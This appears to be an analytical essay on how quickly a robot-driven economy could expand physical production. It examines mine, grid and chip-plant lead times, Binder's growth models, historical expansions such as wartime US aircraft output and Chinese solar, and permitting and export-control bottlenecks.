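Existing mines are the quickest source of new supply. In a year, the projected copper shortfall for 2035 has narrowed from about 30% of demand to 25%. *Copper supply gap* (2026), an opinion article on the IEA's figures, attributes this almost entirely to expansions and extensions of existing mines. Such expansions avoid most of the exploration that a new mine needs, but their cost per tonne of capacity has risen 65% since 2020, according to *Acid test*, a report on the same figures.

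### Smelters, power lines and chip plants

Other industrial facilities take less time than mines, but they still take years.

| Facility | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Copper smelter | 2 to 3 years | Construction and testing |
| High-voltage line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years | Permits |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years from order to delivery | Queues at the factories |
| Chip plant | About 2 years from the start of construction | Construction and installing equipment |

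The smelter figure is typical of recent plants. Freeport's smelter at Gresik in Indonesia was built between October 2021 and June 2024, but a fire in October 2024 delayed normal production until 2025. The times for power lines and transformers come from the IEA's 2025 work on electricity grids. John VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) gives the average time for chip plants built between 1990 and 2020.

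Building a power line is quick compared with getting permission for it. Developers proposed SunZia, a nearly 900 km line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and started construction in 2023. China built a line almost four times as long, from Changji to Guquan, in about three years.

A manufacturer needs months to wind, dry and test a large transformer, and the rest of the wait for delivery is a queue for factory space and skilled workers. Robots could shorten the queue by expanding the factories, if the factories could also get enough of the special steel that transformers contain.

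### How a delay slows compound growth

A delay slows growth because the equipment that enters service today came from the smaller economy that existed when work on it began. Suppose that the machines in service can build as many machines again in a year, and that none wear out. If each new machine takes *d* years to enter service, the growth rate *g* satisfies

**g = e^(−g × d)**

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
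|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 15 months |
| 2 years | 0.43 | 20 months |
| 5 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years |
| 16 years | 0.13 | 5.4 years |

The first six months of delay reduce growth more than the next eighteen. Even with a 16-year delay for every machine in the economy, growth would still be faster than any large country has sustained.

Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures, which lower the growth rate he calculates from 0.70 to 0.59. The six months is the average time between a material's installation and the structure's opening. Since some materials go in at the start and others just before opening, it allows about a year for construction. That is reasonable for factories, since Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but mines and power lines usually take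 much longer.

If mines are the only things that are slow to build, companies can compensate by starting more of them. With construction taking 2.3 years and demand doubling every year, they would need almost four times as much mining capacity under construction as in operation. This would lower Binder's maximum growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.78, because metal mines make up so little of the economy's capital.

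A long lead time is therefore mainly a problem at the start of a boom, before anyone has started building the extra mines. If opening a mine still took 16 years, companies would also have to prepare for demand 65,000 times as large, and none would do so.

### The shift to heavy industry

The American economy could not immediately grow at Binder's maximum rate, even if every robot worked perfectly, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2: Transition Dynamics*, Binder estimates how long it would take to shift production toward machinery.

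He begins with a simple version. Investors put a share *s* of today's GDP each year into a separate robot economy, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If it needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the size of the old economy after

**ln(1 + k × g / s) / g**

years. Americans now spend about 13% of GDP on new buildings and equipment. If all of this went to the robot economy, total output would double in about five years. Investing only 0.1% of GDP would lengthen that to about twelve, because growth soon matters more than the initial investment.

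Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which to expand, while households keep consuming as they do now. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, since everything needs energy and power generation is slow to expand. If plants run day and night and there are no construction delays, utility output first doubles in 2.4 years, then in another 1.4, then in another 1.1.

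The next table adds delays and limits the share of GDP that people invest.

| | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling, investing up to 50% of GDP | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| First doubling, investing up to 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Second doubling complete, investing up to 50% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| Second doubling complete, investing up to 30% | 6.6 | 8.5 | More than 10 |

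Investing more than about 70% of GDP would not speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery could not expand any faster. Scrapping existing assets would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but people still need most of them, and houses are of little use for building factories.

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. In his projection, robot numbers pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. He checks the early part of the projection against an Epoch AI analysis, which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

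His estimate could be too long, since heavy industry would probably have grown before robots could do every job. China, which makes more than half of the world's steel, might also need less time than the United States to make the shift. But the estimate could also be too short, because the planner in his model never builds the wrong factory or waits for a permit. The model also allows American metal output to double within months, which is much easier for one country that can import ore than for the whole world. Because new mines take two years or more, the first doubling would probably take longer than four years unless producers quickly replaced copper with aluminium.

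### How fast people have expanded production before

Some industries have grown about as fast as a boom would require.

| Expansion | Period | Growth | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft built per year | 1940–43 | 14-fold | 9 months |
| US aluminium output | 1939–43 | 5.6-fold | 19 months |
| Chinese solar capacity | 2020–25 | 4.7-fold | 2.2 years |
| Indonesian nickel mining | 2017–24 | 6.4-fold | 2.6 years |
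| US GDP | 1940–43 | 64% | 4.2 years |
| US copper mining | 1940–43 | 24% | 10 years |

American aircraft output grew fastest because the aircraft industry, like the synthetic rubber industry, began small and could draw on the rest of the economy. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and bombers. The government rationed petrol, meat, sugar and shoes, and war spending reached about 40% of GDP.

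The US economy also had spare capacity in 1940, when about one worker in seven was unemployed and steelworks had idle furnaces. Alexander Field's *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) finds that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as firms struggled with unfamiliar products and erratic supplies. A robot-driven boom would also begin with unfamiliar products, and it would have less idle capacity, although existing plants could run for longer hours.

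Copper mining hardly kept pace, even though the government paid extra for copper from expensive mines. Copper was so short that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for its magnets. Miners were leaving for better-paid work in shipyards and factories, so the government closed gold mines to free up workers, and the army released several thousand soldiers to work in mines. Robots would have eased the labor shortage. But three years was also too short to find and develop many new deposits, even with more workers.

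China's solar expansion was fast for peacetime. The country installed 93 gigawatts of panels in May 2025 alone, as developers rushed to beat a change in pricing rules. Production of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, was the slowest to expand. Polysilicon plants take longer to build than panel factories, so the price of polysilicon rose about fivefold between 2020 and 2022. Companies then built far too many plants, and the price collapsed. Reuters reported that five large solar manufacturers cut about 87,000 jobs in 2024, nearly a third of their workforce.

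Solar power in China grew quickly partly because it was a small part of the country's energy system. China's total electricity use rose by less than 7% a year over the same period. A boom would need total electricity supply to grow at least as fast as solar did.

Indonesia's nickel industry is better evidence of how fast mining can expand. After the government banned exports of raw ore, mainly Chinese companies built coal-powered smelters beside the deposits. Geologists already knew where the ore was, and it lay close to the surface. The expansion destroyed forests and endangered workers, 21 of whom died in an explosion at one smelter in December 2023. So mining output can double in under three years when companies know where the ore is and the government wants it mined. But in modern times, worldwide production of a metal that the whole economy depends on has never grown that fast.

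### Shortages in the AI build-out

The rush to build data centres is a small test of how quickly supply responds when buyers have plenty of money. Memory chips ran short in late 2025, and the shortage became severe in 2026. AI processors use a type of memory that takes about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory, so manufacturers had less capacity left to make chips for phones and computers. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary memory almost doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Micron, an American manufacturer, had said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two thirds of some major customers' demand. It did not expect the first chips from its new plant in Idaho until mid-2027.

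Power is scarce too. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically taken five years to go from applying for a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The price that PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, pays for guaranteed generating capacity rose more than elevenfold over three yearly auctions. Its December 2025 auction still secured less capacity than PJM wanted.

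By the end of 2025, large users in Texas had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of demand, over twice the highest load the state's grid had ever served. Many of these requests were speculative, since developers often apply in several places for one project. Each approval changed the power flows that earlier studies had assumed, so engineers had to redo those studies. The grid operator therefore began planning to study projects in batches.

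Some manufacturers chose not to expand as fast as they could. GE Vernova had almost no gas turbines left to sell for delivery before 2029, but planned to raise its yearly output by only a fifth between 2026 and 2028. Turbine makers remember the early 2000s, when orders collapsed soon after they had expanded. Suppliers in a boom would have the same reason for caution until they believed the growth would last.

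Builders found ways around some shortages. Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI processors in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power. The turbines ran for about a year before the county granted a permit, and residents objected to the pollution.

### Would advanced chips be the bottleneck?

Readers of Binder's first post disagreed about whether a boom would run short of the most advanced chips. One suspected that chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year, but would probably not prevent a fairly fast boom. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that building more plants could compensate for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether money can speed up a very large expansion of a very complex industry. He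 thought the shortage might appear around the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader suggested that older types of chips would be much easier to make in quantity.

Binder had not studied the question in detail, and a small share of costs doesn't prove that supply could grow quickly. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, unsigned notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, puts output at about 70 of these machines a year, growing by less than 10% a year to about 100 by 2030. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* adds that engineers must run real wafers through thousands of steps to find out what causes defects, no matter how good their software is.

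Whether chip supply could keep up depends mostly on how much computing a robot needs. Binder estimates that one eight-processor server could run enough robots to replace over a hundred workers. At that rate, 100 million robots working around the clock would need about 27 million processors of the type Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips already had the computing power of more than 15 million of these processors. Replacing everyone now employed in the world would take around 220 million, or a few doublings of that stock. But Binder's estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred. If robots needed a hundred times as much computing, chips would probably be the main bottleneck for years.

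Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of skilled people will probably limit the chips made by 2034 to 10^36 calculations in total. On Binder's figures, that is enough for about 30 trillion years of human-level work, so it would not constrain a robot boom. AI able to replace engineers would also relieve the shortage. The paper is therefore weak evidence that chips would hold back a boom, though machines and testing could still hold one back.

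### Permits, local opposition and export controls

Many of the delays described so far come from laws and politics. S&P Global (2024) found that American mines take almost 29 years to develop, though that figure includes projects that have not opened. According to The Deep Dive, the same study found averages of 27 years in Canada, 20 in Australia, and 10 to 15 in Ghana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Laos. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) gives 19.1 years for the United States and 15.5 worldwide. Geology can't easily explain such large gaps between countries. The Deep Dive names lawsuits and overlapping federal and state rules as important causes of delay in the United States.

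The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona, discovered in the mid-1990s, lies under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. In March 2026 a court allowed its owners to acquire the land, and the federal government approved the final environmental study. Manalo reports that the project still needs state permits for water, air and waste, and that production may not start until the mid-2030s. Robots could not resolve the dispute over the land, but they could help with construction, which will take longer than usual because the ore is a kilometre down.

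Governments can also withdraw permission. Ecuador revoked the environmental licence for the Loma Larga gold project in October 2025, four months after granting it, because local people feared for their water. In 2023, Panama closed a mine that produced about 1.5% of the world's copper, after mass protests and a court ruling against the mine's contract.

Mining permits are often slow because they protect people from harm. A fast approval could lead to poisoned water or a burst dam. Better surveys and cheaper waste treatment might satisfy some opponents sooner, but others don't want a mine on their land. Court cases and public hearings also take time because people have to follow the arguments, and robots can't speed that up much.

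Processing is more concentrated than mining, which gives a few governments power over other countries' supply. Langford, a writer for a mining trade magazine, reports that China refines about 45% of the world's copper and more than 80% of its gallium and germanium, which are both used in electronics. Germanium costs nearly three times as much in Europe as in China, according to Crux Investor. Export controls on rare earths have already delayed production at factories in other countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo now also limits its cobalt exports, and the IEA expects this to cause a shortage.

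Building refineries elsewhere is slow partly because there are too few suppliers of the equipment and chemicals they need. The IEA notes that only a handful of companies make key equipment for processing battery graphite. It also describes an unexpected shortage of sulphuric acid, which refiners use to process copper, lithium and rare earths. The fighting that closed the Strait of Hormuz disrupted supplies, and China then restricted exports. Trying to double the economy every year would probably expose many such dependencies at once.

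### Would competition between states remove the delays?

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to speed up growth considerably but doubts that growth of 30% a year could last. He argues that models of explosive growth assume that doubling machines and AI workers at least doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually slows. He cites research showing that the productivity of American research falls by half every 13 years. He also thinks that technology and institutions explain differences in wealth between countries better than the quantity of machines and workers does. As evidence, he notes that people who move from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40% of the wage gap with Americans.

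Hammond is right about the very long run, but slightly diminishing returns would take a long time to slow growth much. Growth would halve only after about ten doublings of the machines, as it would with a fixed resource that earns a tenth of income. His point about research does not apply to Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas. The argument about institutions is harder to answer, because an economy can't manufacture trustworthy courts or public consent the way it builds robots.

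Hammond also warns that an economy that only built more machines would end in collapsing profits and waste like China's empty cities. The solar glut is a small example. Binder expects rivalry to keep investment high and thinks this rivalry would undermine attempts to restrict robots. If one American state banned them, factories would move to another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail if others could obtain the robots.

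In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the possibility that authoritarian governments could expand industry faster. A country could then lose the race to develop advanced AI but still overtake its rivals in industrial capacity. China's record of building power lines and solar farms makes this plausible.

The history of refining partly supports Binder. Much refining moved to China, where costs were lower and rules often looser, and rich countries are now trying to rebuild their own because they fear depending on a rival. But rivalry has not yet sped up mining much. Although many governments have reformed permitting in the last few years to secure critical minerals, Manalo still finds that permits are the main cause of delay. The stakes would be far higher in a robot-driven boom, however, and during the Second World War the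 American government overrode private interests within months once it believed the country's survival was at risk.

Competition between countries would also do more to speed up factories than mines. A company can move a robot factory to a country that welcomes it, but it has to mine copper where the copper is. Chile, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo produce nearly half of the world's copper. A government racing its rivals could speed up its own approvals, but it would have to use persuasion, payments or threats to get these countries to speed up theirs.
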